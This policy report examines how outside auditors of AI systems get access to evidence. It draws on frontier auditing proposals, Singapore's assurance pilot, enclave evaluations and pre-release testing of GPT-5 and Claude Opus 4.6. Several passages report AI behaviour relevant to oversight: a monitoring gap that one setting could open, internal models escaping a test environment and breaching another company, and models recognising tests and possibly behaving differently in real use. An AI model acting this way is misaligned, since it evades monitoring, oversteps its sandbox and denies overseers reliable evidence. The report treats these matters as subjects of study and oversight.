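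The levels differ most in what the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts the company's word, so it can say only that it found no evidence of a given danger in three weeks of testing. At level 2, it repeats a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose a company that reported only favourable results. It still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. At level 4, it drops even that assumption. One use the paper gives for this level is checking an agreement between the United States and China.

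*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. It projected that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027 respectively if large investments began soon. The paper acknowledges that some fields would not call a level 1 engagement an audit.

A guideline could tie the wording of an auditor's conclusions to the access the auditor had, without adopting the levels. An auditor who has read only documents could write that the developer's procedures address bias, but not that the tool is fair. This would help stop readers from mistaking a shallow inspection for a deep one. The levels suit ordinary audits less well, because each higher level increases access to both the system and the organisation. A bias audit may need thousands of real hiring decisions and hardly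 any interviews, while a review of management procedures needs the reverse.

The paper also proposes that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. For the hiring tool, a certificate might cover version 4.2 with the supermarket's current cut-off score. If the developer released version 4.3, the certificate would be suspended until the auditor had reviewed the change.

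### Access agreements and missing evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* would put the terms of access in a written agreement. The agreement would say what auditors may examine, how they may use and store it, and when the company may widen, narrow or withdraw access. Auditors who misused information would face contractual liability and professional sanctions. An independent mediator would settle disputes quickly. A delay can have the same effect as a refusal. If the parties spend ten working days arguing about one dataset, an auditor with a three-week engagement has five left to analyse it.

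For the most sensitive material, the paper proposes a "clean room" like those used in company mergers, an isolated space where a few people can read documents that their colleagues never see. It also calls for test environments that prevent the company from watching the auditor's tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) focuses on this problem, arguing that existing methods protect the evaluator's privacy especially poorly, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides.

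Auditors also need computing capacity and high query limits. The earlier example of a fault in one application out of 10,000 required about 30,000 test applications. If the developer capped the auditor at 100 a day, the test would take 300 days, yet the developer could truthfully say it had granted access.

None of these terms reveals evidence that the developer has left out. For the highest levels of assurance, *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore adds checks on selective disclosure:

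- Compute accounting compares the computing power a company used with the training and testing it has declared. A large unexplained remainder may point to a model that the auditor has not seen.
- Random sampling lets the auditor, instead of the company, choose which logs to open.
- Comparing public with private documents can show where the company has told outsiders something different.
- Protected channels, and possibly rewards, encourage employees to report what the company has withheld.

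Compute accounting is technically difficult, and few sellers of hiring software could supply it. Random sampling is much easier. Take the developer that ran ten internal tests and sent only the seven good results. If the auditor picks four entries at random from the developer's testing log and asks for the matching reports, it has an 83% chance of picking at least one of the three hidden tests. This works only if the log lists all ten tests, so a guideline would need to specify a log that the system writes automatically and staff cannot edit.

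### When a developer refuses

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company. The company and the auditor could take disagreements to arbitration. The paper cites accounting standards as precedents, but an accountant who lacks evidence usually qualifies or withholds an opinion, which is milder than presuming a fault.

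How much an auditor should infer from a refusal depends on how often developers of sound tools also refuse. Suppose 1,000 developers each make one hiring tool, and 100 of the tools have a serious fault. When asked for test results, 60% of the developers of faulty tools refuse, as do 20% of the developers of sound tools, who fear leaks or have poor records. Most refusals then come from developers of sound tools (180, against 60 from developers of faulty ones), and a refusal raises the probability of a serious fault from 10% to only 25%.

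Suppose a guideline offers a secure reading room and standard confidentiality terms, so that only 5% of developers with sound tools still refuse. Their refusals fall from 180 to 45, and a developer that refuses now has a 57% chance of having a faulty tool. It is therefore fairer to draw an adverse inference from a refusal after the guideline has removed the ordinary reasons for refusing. Without those safeguards, most of the firms penalised would be cautious ones with sound tools.

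A guideline could list acceptable reasons for withholding information and pair each with an alternative, such as inspection on the developer's premises or records with names removed. A developer that never kept a record should say so, and the auditor could report the gap as a weakness in the developer's record-keeping. Commercial sensitivity would not be a sufficient reason by itself if the developer had refused on-site inspection.

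### Working inside the company

Some proposals would bring outside auditors into the developer's offices instead of only sending them information. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call for evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a frontier developer's systems, staff and documents. The lead author and several co-authors work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

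Their case begins with frontier companies' internal use of AI agents to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. Whether this is safe depends on what the agents are allowed to do and who checks them, which an outsider cannot learn by querying a finished model. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and it would go out of date as the real systems changed.

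Charnock and colleagues also expect that evaluators on site will follow up unexpected findings more easily and notice when practice differs from the documents. They argue that working on the developer's premises can be safer than remote access, which may send login credentials over the internet. Evaluators who already know the systems can start investigating sooner after an incident.

Their main evidence comes from a pilot in March 2026, in which one evaluator from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could remove an agent's activity from monitoring. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The pilot makes it plausible that evaluators with inside access find faults that outside testing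 misses. But nobody gave a remote evaluator the same documents and time, so the pilot doesn't show how much of the benefit came from working on site.

Charnock and colleagues organise the design of an assessment around seven questions, and their answers could serve as headings for a guideline:

- What may evaluators examine? At a minimum, how the developer monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use.
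- How do they gather information? They combine systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work, and check each source against the others.
- How long does the assessment last? Ideally it is continuous. A fixed period is easier to plan but can end before the evaluators have followed up what they found.
- When does it take place? If continuous access is not yet feasible, at regular intervals and after serious incidents or major changes. A developer that chooses the date itself may invite evaluators when it expects a good result.
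- What terms govern it? The parties agree beforehand on access, security, independence and legal protection for testing in good faith.
- What do they publish? Detailed reports at least every three months, over which the evaluators keep editorial control.
- Who hears about serious problems? A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body. In time, the most serious unresolved concerns should also go to a government body.

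Their rule on extra requests would transfer easily to other audits. The developer should grant any request for additional information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluator. Without this rule, an auditor who finds something unexpected would have to negotiate for evidence that neither side had foreseen needing.

The rule on publication is harder to get right. Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad, and evaluators would state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly illustrates such a statement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR published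 its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore knew that the conclusions rested largely on evidence they could not check.

A narrower right to redact might not have changed much. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material the company cannot share publicly. The redaction rules that Charnock and colleagues take as a model also protect commercially sensitive material. If a guideline does not define that term, the developer can decide how much the public learns. One remedy is to send the full report to someone outside the company who can judge the redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving unredacted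 reports to boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Those claims then determine what an auditor should see. If a developer says its hiring tool treats men and women alike, the auditor needs scores and outcomes by sex. This keeps requests relevant and makes them harder to dismiss as speculative. But a developer can avoid scrutiny of a problem by claiming nothing about it, so a guideline for ordinary products would need some questions that apply whatever the developer has claimed.

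### Minimum terms for independence

Access is worth less if the auditor has reason to please the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, addresses this in a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AEF-1 covers three points:

- The evaluator's payment must not depend on its results.
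- Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.
- Evaluators choose their own methods, so that they do more than confirm the company's preferred tests.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, extends these ideas to evaluators inside companies. Under its conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators, or have other significant business with them. They should invite several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. This last condition could go into a guideline almost unchanged, since it takes little effort to meet and lets readers judge how much an audit is worth.

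A psychological objection to such standards is that influence rarely takes the form of a payment for a good result. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. The standard requires disclosure when a competitor owns the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. Redrafting could close these gaps. Bak-Coleman also complains that an evaluator may soften a report because it hopes the company will invite it back, which would be harder to address.

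*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that an auditor may believe future work or continued access depends on its results, even when payment does not. It calls for urgent research into payment models that do not make auditors depend on the companies they audit, with progress by the end of 2026. But an evaluator funded entirely by a charity or a government would still need the developer to give it access. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, although this would lose some knowledge of the developer's systems. If developers answered any customer's auditor, a supermarket would choose who examined its hiring tool, and the developer could not quietly replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one.

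### The two fullest proposals compared

*Frontier AI Auditing* and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cover the widest range of terms. The last column shows how a guideline for ordinary AI products might adapt these terms.

| Term | *Frontier AI Auditing* | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Possible version for ordinary products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Systems, computing hardware and governance, in more depth at higher levels | Systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of comparable employees | Only what the audit question needs, with a separate list for each type of audit |
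| Timing | Weeks at level 1, continuous at level 4; extra reviews after major changes | Continuous, with targeted investigations after incidents | Before purchase, then once a year and after major updates |
| Confidentiality | Secure environments, clean rooms, non-disclosure agreements and liability for leaks | Company laptops, activity logs, limits on copies and waiting periods before joining a competitor | Standard confidentiality clause; sensitive files stay on the holder's servers |
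| Publication | Summary or redacted report in public; full report for the board and sometimes regulators | Detailed reports at least quarterly; narrow right to redact; public response from the developer | Short public report that lists the access received; full report for the client |
| Refusal | Adverse inference if the company lacks adequate justification, with arbitration | Specific reason, which the developer shares with the evaluator | Written reason and an alternative form of access; the auditor publishes unresolved refusals |

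The two approaches to refusal would work better together. A duty to give reasons does little if the developer faces no consequences for giving a bad one, and an auditor cannot fairly draw an adverse inference without knowing why the developer refused.

### Leaks, lawsuits and cost

Employee-like access could let evaluators learn too much. They may overhear conversations or see systems outside their brief, and a developer cannot take back what they learn. Charnock and colleagues propose separate workspaces, supervision, company-managed devices, checks on anything that leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Like Casper and colleagues, they argue that if the restrictions on evaluators are strong enough, employees may in some respects pose the greater risk. That comparison is fair, but few people have the skills for this work, and the waiting period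 would deter some of them by barring them from their most likely next job.

Developers may also fear that an assessment will create evidence that could be used against them. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. A voluntary scheme could therefore expose participating companies to a legal risk that others avoid. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never reveal wrongdoing would provide no assurance. They suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle court orders, and letting the developer correct factual errors and publish a response.

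Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer stop publication of the findings, but they leave it out of their final recommendations. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but, as they acknowledge, it would block publication in the cases where the public most needs the report. Under their version, the evaluator would still disclose the purpose and dates of the engagement, so readers who noticed that an assessment had produced no report could draw their own conclusions.

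Charnock and colleagues argue that contract templates, a single liaison officer and overlap with the work of taking on new staff would limit costs. They add that preventing incidents saves money. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later reported "great cost and delays" to its research. On-site evaluators might not have prevented this incident, but an audit looks inexpensive compared with the sums involved in frontier research.

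The same reply does not help small companies. A company with $3 million in annual revenue would spend 10% to 20% of it on a single level 1 audit. Neither proposal addresses this, since both are about frontier developers. If a guideline copied their lists, large suppliers would comply, and small ones would either ignore it or lose customers that insisted on it. Buyers might then learn more from an audit about a supplier's size than about its product.

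Asking for less can also go wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, worries that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, its paper on the subject, gives the example of New York City's law on audits of hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A shorter list for hiring tools therefore has to keep the evidence about what happens to applicants, even if it leaves out most of what an auditor of a frontier model would want to know.

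### A worked example: auditing a CV-screening tool

The schedule below is an invented example of such a list. It is for the supermarket chain discussed earlier, which has hired an auditor to find out whether its CV-screening tool disadvantages applicants because of their sex or ethnicity. The auditor will assess the tool against the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination in recruitment in Great Britain. The software company that built the tool is not a party to the audit contract.

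In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe that few resources for evaluating AI address both the process behind a system and the outcomes it produces, both of which this schedule covers.

| Item | Who holds it | Access that suffices | Safeguard | What the auditor writes after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job criteria, cut-off score and instructions to managers | Supermarket | Copies and a demonstration | Confidentiality clause | "We could not establish how scores affect interviews." |
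| 2. Last year's applications, with job, score and interview decision | Supermarket, or the developer if it hosts the records | One row per application, with a random number in place of the name | Analysis on the holder's server; no copies | "We did not examine real decisions. Our findings concern invented applications only." |
| 3. Applicants' sex and ethnicity | Supermarket, from its equality monitoring forms | Two extra columns in the same rows | Separate staff join the data; no published figure for fewer than ten people | "We could not compare real outcomes between groups." |
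| 4. Test account | Developer | Black-box access to the live version with the supermarket's settings, for at least 10,000 queries | Developer agrees not to read the test applications | "We did not test whether a different name alone changes the score." |
| 5. Change log | Developer | Dated list of the past year's updates | Developer may leave out code | "We cannot confirm how long the tested version has been in use." |
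| 6. Training data | Developer | Description of its sources, dates and jobs, the groups it covers, and who judged the past applicants | No personal records; samples on site only if tests find a gap | "We cannot say whether the tool learned from biased decisions." |
| 7. Developer's own bias tests | Developer | Log of every test, with full reports | Read-only viewing | "The developer withheld its own tests, which may record problems we did not find." |
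| 8. Inputs and inner workings | Developer | List of the details the model reads; white-box analysis only if tests find an unexplained gap | Developer runs the auditor's analysis on its own servers | "We could not determine which information drives the scores." |
| 9. Complaints and managers' overrides | Supermarket, and the developer for its other customers | Log without names | Removal of identifying details | "We do not know whether others have reported similar problems." |

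The supermarket might offer a summary in place of item 2, since summaries raise fewer privacy concerns. Here is why the auditor should ask for the individual rows:

| Jobs | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 120 of 200 (60%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Management | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Total | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |

Women did slightly better than men in the totals but worse in both kinds of job. They came out ahead overall only because more of them applied for warehouse work, where interviews were easier to get. This does not prove discrimination, because the men and women may have had different qualifications. But an auditor who saw only the totals would have had no reason to look further.

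The auditor also needs records for many applicants. Detecting a difference between interview rates of 30% and 27% requires about 3,500 applicants in each group, assuming an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If only two in five applicants fill in the monitoring form, each group must contain nearly 9,000. Even then, the applicants who left it blank may differ from the rest. Some ethnic groups will be too small for a reliable comparison, and the auditor should say which ones.

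The test account in item 4 lets the auditor check whether an applicant's name affects the outcome. The auditor submits pairs of applications that are identical except for a name associated with another sex or ethnic group. If changing the name moved 1% of applicants across the cut-off, 300 pairs would give a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once. The account must use the supermarket's settings, because the same score may lead to an interview at one company and a rejection at another.

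Items 6 and 8 limit the burden on the developer. The auditor starts with a description and a list, and asks for samples of training data or white-box analysis only if the tests reveal a gap that the auditor cannot explain. A developer whose tool passed would mainly supply a test account, a few documents and a log of its tests, and could reuse most of these for other customers.

Some refusals matter more than others. The auditor can do most of its work without item 9. It can still test invented applications without item 3, and compare real outcomes without item 4. If it is refused both items 3 and 4, it has almost no evidence about bias and should decline to give a conclusion. The supermarket should not then be able to publish a review of the remaining documents as a "bias audit".

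The reasons for a refusal also affect what the auditor can infer. If the supermarket never collected data on ethnicity, the missing column is a weakness in its monitoring and is little evidence about the tool. If the developer licensed its training data on terms that forbid sharing, it has a reasonable ground for offering only a description. It has less reason to withhold the tests in item 7, because it wrote them itself and read-only viewing carries little risk of a leak. If it admits that the tests exist but refuses to show them, the auditor can reasonably draw an adverse inference.

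The report should also name the company that refused. Otherwise readers may blame the supermarket for information that the software company withheld, or blame the software company for records that the supermarket never kept. If the software company built its tool on a frontier laboratory's language model, neither company may know what data that model was trained on. The auditor would then record the model's name and version, and state that the audit's findings on training data cover only the data that the software company added.

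## Trials that gave outside testers access

Singapore has come closest to trying out the relationship that a UK guideline would govern. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the digital regulator, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI products and 16 specialist testing firms. Other trials have covered questions that Singapore's pilot did not, such as how to test a model without exchanging secrets and how to examine the people and procedures behind a system.

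### How the Singapore pairings worked

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot in which each product had to be in use or heading for release, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. Testers examined the whole product, not just the language model inside it, but did not review management procedures.

Within these rules, each pair settled its own terms. Some deployers found a tester themselves, and the foundation introduced the others to one. Deployers named the risks that worried them most, and the pairs tested some of these in the few weeks available. The foundation's report contains no model contract or common list of documents, so the British consortium can borrow little from it on confidentiality or refusals. IMDA and the foundation also chose not to see the test results. This may have reassured companies,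 but it means outsiders do not know how many faults the testers found.

Ten testers used their own testing platforms, which were hard to install on a deployer's network at short notice. They could manage without installation if the product accepted queries from outside, or if the deployer sent anonymised records of what went into and came out of it. At least two deployers let the tester into a staging environment, a private copy of the product. The foundation counted the difficulties that testers met:

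| Difficulty | Cases out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or creating suitable test data | 13 |
| Slow or limited connections to the product | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions | 5 |
| Too little detail about the steps inside the product | 4 |
| Getting time with subject experts | 4 |
| Different results when a test was repeated | 3 |

The restrictions in the third row affected test data, system prompts and sometimes the product itself. These figures fill a gap in the UK roadmap, but they probably understate the problem, because companies that volunteer for testing, knowing that the results will stay private, are likely to be more open than most. Sharing alone would not solve the most common difficulty, because the deployer often had no suitable data to share.

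In one pairing, which resembled the supermarket's audit, a firm called Fairly tested a candidate-screening tool for bias using impact ratios. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. In the supermarket's invented figures for management jobs, the ratio for women would be 0.67 (20% divided by 30%). The calculation requires only the outcomes and each applicant's group, so a tester can do it without seeing the model.

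### A hospital's report summariser, from scoping to result

The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how Changi General Hospital and its tester, the consulting company SoftServe, examined a tool the hospital built. The tool reads and summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, then follows American guidelines to recommend when the patient should come back.

The hospital was first concerned that the tool might get clinical facts wrong and that its advice might not follow the guidelines. It also doubted the off-the-shelf metric it had been using to score the summaries. For the test, it supplied about 100 past reports with patients' identities removed, along with correct answers from medical experts. SoftServe worked in a secure staging environment.

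The tool normally wrote a paragraph, which is hard to check automatically, so the hospital changed the tool's instructions to make it list eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, in a fixed format. SoftServe compared those facts with the experts' answers and compared the recommendations separately. It also turned the guidelines into a computer program to check whether the tool's advice followed from the facts it had extracted.

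Sometimes the tool gave the right advice based on a wrong fact. Under the American guidelines, for example, a patient with three or four small adenomas (a common kind of precancerous polyp) should return in three to five years, and a patient with five should return in three. If the tool misses one of four adenomas, its advice is still correct, but if it misses one of five, the patient may come back too late. A tester who saw only the recommendations would have marked the first case as a success and not learned that the same error could delay care in the second.

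SoftServe's own program was incomplete too, since it left out some unusual cases. Without the experts' answers, SoftServe might have blamed the tool for these.

The work took around 30 hours, and the scores remain confidential. A test on 100 reports is too small to establish that a clinical tool is safe, because even if the tool had made no mistakes, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%. The case study suggests that estimating accuracy in real use would take about 1,000 reports, and a perfect score on that many would lower the upper limit to 0.3%. The results also call for caution because the hospital changed the instructions, so SoftServe tested a slightly different version from the one doctors had been using.

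### What access to intermediate steps changed

Two firms tested the same Changi Airport chatbot with different access. The chatbot filters each question, looks up airport information, drafts a reply and checks the draft before sending it. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts, but the agreed scope of its test covered only the replies. It could therefore count harmful replies, but when a reply was harmless, it could not tell whether the model had refused or a filter had blocked the harmful content. The airport would need to know this before replacing the filter.

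Guardrails AI had a copy of the chatbot's knowledge base, so it could split each reply into claims and check them against the source. This directly tests for invented information. The two firms were asking different questions, so comparing them does not show how much the extra access alone helped.

Although access was limited to the chatbot's replies, the airport and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on the work. The chatbot's developer needed roughly another week to build and document a connection between the two systems.

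Knowing a product's design can also help a tester attack it. The AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) describes how Advai, a British assurance company, tested a WhatsApp service that checks suspicious messages. Once Advai knew how the service's AI agent passed work from one step to the next, it could aim its attacks more precisely. The foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), on an assistant for investigating money laundering, recommends building in traceability and thorough logging from the start so that testers can follow such steps. To help with this, a guideline would have to reach developers before an auditor arrives.

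### Singapore's guidance since the pilot

In January 2026, Singapore published IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines that draw on the pilot and on feedback from more than 60 companies. It separates output testing, which treats the product as a black box, from component testing, which examines parts such as filters, system prompts and document search. IMDA recommends component testing mainly when outputs are unsatisfactory, but adds that it can also find faults behind satisfactory answers, as it did at the hospital.

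The kit explains how to test but does not set out what information a client should give an outside tester. It could help someone write an information-sharing guideline, because each component test requires information that the tester would have to request. For instance, to check whether a chatbot found the right documents, a tester has to see which documents it retrieved.

IMDA also repeats a mistake from a guest article in the pilot's main report. The article says that about 10,000 prompts give 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. But 10,000 random prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, and 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000.

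The pilot has continued since July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the OECD lists as an ongoing initiative. Testers may charge for their work, and the AI Verify Foundation has said it is working towards paying part of the fee. But the money would go to the builder or deployer, so the tester would still depend on its client. The foundation also runs a programme to accredit testing firms.

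### Testing a model without exchanging secrets

If a tester sends valuable questions to a developer's system, the questions may end up in the training data of a later model, which would then score well because it had seen the test. The developer does not want to hand over its model. The enclave pilot, which the UK roadmap cites as an example of secure technical access, was meant to protect both the questions and the model.

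An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything it works on, so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the software inside, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how the two sides can use this:

1. The developer gathers its model and the code that runs it, while the tester gathers its questions and scoring code.
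2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. It can switch the machine off but cannot look inside.
3. Both ask for the signed fingerprint and compare it with that of the software they expect.
4. If necessary, each supplies a mock version of its material, so that the other can write code that fits.
5. Both upload the real material in encrypted form, then review the code that the other side wants to run. They may hide trade secrets in the code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
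6. When both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them. It then shuts down.

OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute) tried an earlier version of this in 2024. They used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a public biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the parties took 28 minutes on a call to agree and run the test, including 71 seconds waiting for the computers. They had also meant to assess how long each organisation took to obtain internal approval, but gave no figure. The exercise showed that two organisations could follow the procedure. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the exercise missed the central goal, because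 neither side had entrusted a real secret to the enclave.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports an August 2026 trial in which outside evaluators tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing its parameters or showing Google their questions. The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and its staff judged the answers. *Double Blind Evals* gives no scores, so the trial is evidence about the method, not about the model's safety.

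The protection was also weaker than the design allows. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Google's own services signed and checked the fingerprint on Google's cloud. Enclaves are meant to be safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against the user, but here the cloud provider was the company under test. The 2024 trial avoided this conflict of interest by using Microsoft's cloud. A guideline could recommend the same separation at little cost.

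Model size also limits the technique. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that the technique needed large efficiency gains before it could work for frontier models. The Gemini trial made some progress towards those gains, on a machine with a single specialised chip and an expected slowdown of less than 5%. The largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between the chips could leak information about the model.

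For now, Trask, Messing and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power. Standard terms could shorten both.

### What an enclave leaves out

The fingerprint identifies the software in the enclave, but it does not prove that the developer uploaded the model its customers use. A developer could upload a more cautious version and pass. The auditor could ask both the enclave and the public product harmless questions and compare the answers, but a dishonest developer might change only the answers to dangerous questions. The auditor would need release records or an inspection of the live system to be more certain.

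An enclave could be valuable for testing the hiring tool. The supermarket could run real applications through the software company's model without showing the company anyone's personal details, and the auditor could compare the scores by sex and ethnicity. But the auditor could not use the enclave to interview a manager or discover that a complaint went unanswered, and would still need people willing to provide the change log, the complaints and the instructions to managers.

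Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a prototype assessment process with four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each group involved, a scale for rating the system against good practice, and a template for the final report. Assessors interview groups ranging from senior leaders and developers to the people the system affects. They also examine data, models and test results to check what they hear.

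Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a large private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They concluded that the process was usable in both settings and could identify problems specific to each system, but they call this early evidence and ask for larger and longer studies. They define an effective method as one that causes the desired result, such as diagnosing a fault. Two trials by the people who designed the method cannot establish that it caused the result, because another team might have found the same problems with a simpler method.

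The process also depends heavily on the client's cooperation. Kim and colleagues recognise that outside auditors may lack critical data, and a client can further limit what they learn by deciding which employees are available for interview. Kim and colleagues' chart of responsibilities partly addresses this. If it names the person who approved the training data and the client offers someone else for interview, the assessor can see that the person responsible has been left out.

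### Comparing audits with and without a guideline

None of these trials compared assurance with and without an information-sharing guideline, so any claim that a guideline would help auditors find more faults still rests on inference. Singapore's organisers recorded how testers worked and what obstacles they faced, and the enclave teams tested whether a procedure would run at all.

Researchers could test a guideline directly by planting known faults in copies of real products, giving the guideline to a random half of the pairs of clients and auditors, and counting how many faults each group found. Suppose the guideline raised the chance of discovery from 40% to 70%, the hypothetical figures used earlier. With one fault per audit, researchers would need about 84 audits for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold. Singapore arranged a fifth as many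 pairings. At 50 to 100 hours each, a common range in the pilot, the audits would take 4,200 to 8,400 hours in total.

A cheaper study could track how many of an auditor's requested items the company provides and how long it takes. This would show whether a guideline that carries no penalty changes what companies share, though it would not measure audit quality. Singapore's sandbox already introduces deployers to testers, so its organisers could collect these figures without setting up a new programme.

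## Voluntary access to frontier models for outside testers

For several years, frontier AI developers have let outsiders test their models without any law requiring it. The testers include METR, Apollo Research and AISI. Few other assurance providers can match their skills, and developers often want their findings. Even so, these organisations have had a few days to test one model and several weeks to test another, and the developer has decided what else they could see.

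### How access varied from model to model

Testers of OpenAI's GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. By April 2025, some testers had less than a week with o3, the company's new reasoning model, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). The newspaper also reported that testers often worked on earlier versions than the public received. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical, which outsiders could not check without testing both.

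METR had three weeks with o3, which *Details about METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (2025) describes as a relatively short time. METR said it had used only simple software to let the model act as an agent, and it expected more work to bring out better performance. The results were therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what o3 could do. METR also warned that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough to manage its risks.

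OpenAI gave METR more access a few months later. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) reports that METR had about four weeks, could read the model's full written reasoning, and received answers to a checklist of questions about how OpenAI had trained and tested it. The checklist was meant partly to reveal whether OpenAI knew of abilities that METR's tests would miss, and whether the training might have made the written reasoning misleading.

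This information let METR judge risk as well as measure performance. A low test score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that it has the ability and did not show it. The reasoning and OpenAI's answers gave METR grounds for preferring the first explanation. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by greatly accelerating AI research, by copying itself and surviving outside its developer's control, or by sabotaging its developer. But METR had to take OpenAI's answers largely on trust.

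As a condition of access, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication, because it drew on sensitive information. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, so readers could take it into account, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

Apollo Research had much less time with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic described the work in the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), the document it issued with the model to explain its testing. The terms differed in several other ways:

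| Term | METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About four weeks before release | Less than two weeks between first access and release |
| Version | The reasoning version of GPT-5, before release | Two early versions, which arrived two days apart |
| Information beyond the model's answers | Full written reasoning; answers about training and internal tests | Written reasoning in which the model commented on being tested |
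| Developer's control over the text | OpenAI had to approve METR's report | Anthropic published Apollo's position in its own system card |
| Main limits | Reliance on OpenAI's answers; signs that the model sometimes recognised tests | Frequent signs that the model recognised tests; no time to design better ones |
| Result | Catastrophic risk unlikely in the three ways METR considered | No formal assessment |

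Apollo found no new kinds of serious misbehaviour in Opus 4.6. However, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in real use. Apollo decided that learning much more would require substantial new experiments, which would take too long. It therefore gave no verdict, and the system card said that Apollo's testing should not count as evidence either way.

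More time might have solved Apollo's problem, though more documents probably would not have. A guideline could set a minimum test period and recommend that the developer extend it when early results raise a question testers cannot answer before the deadline. Developers would have a commercial reason to resist, since each extra week gives a competitor the chance to release first.

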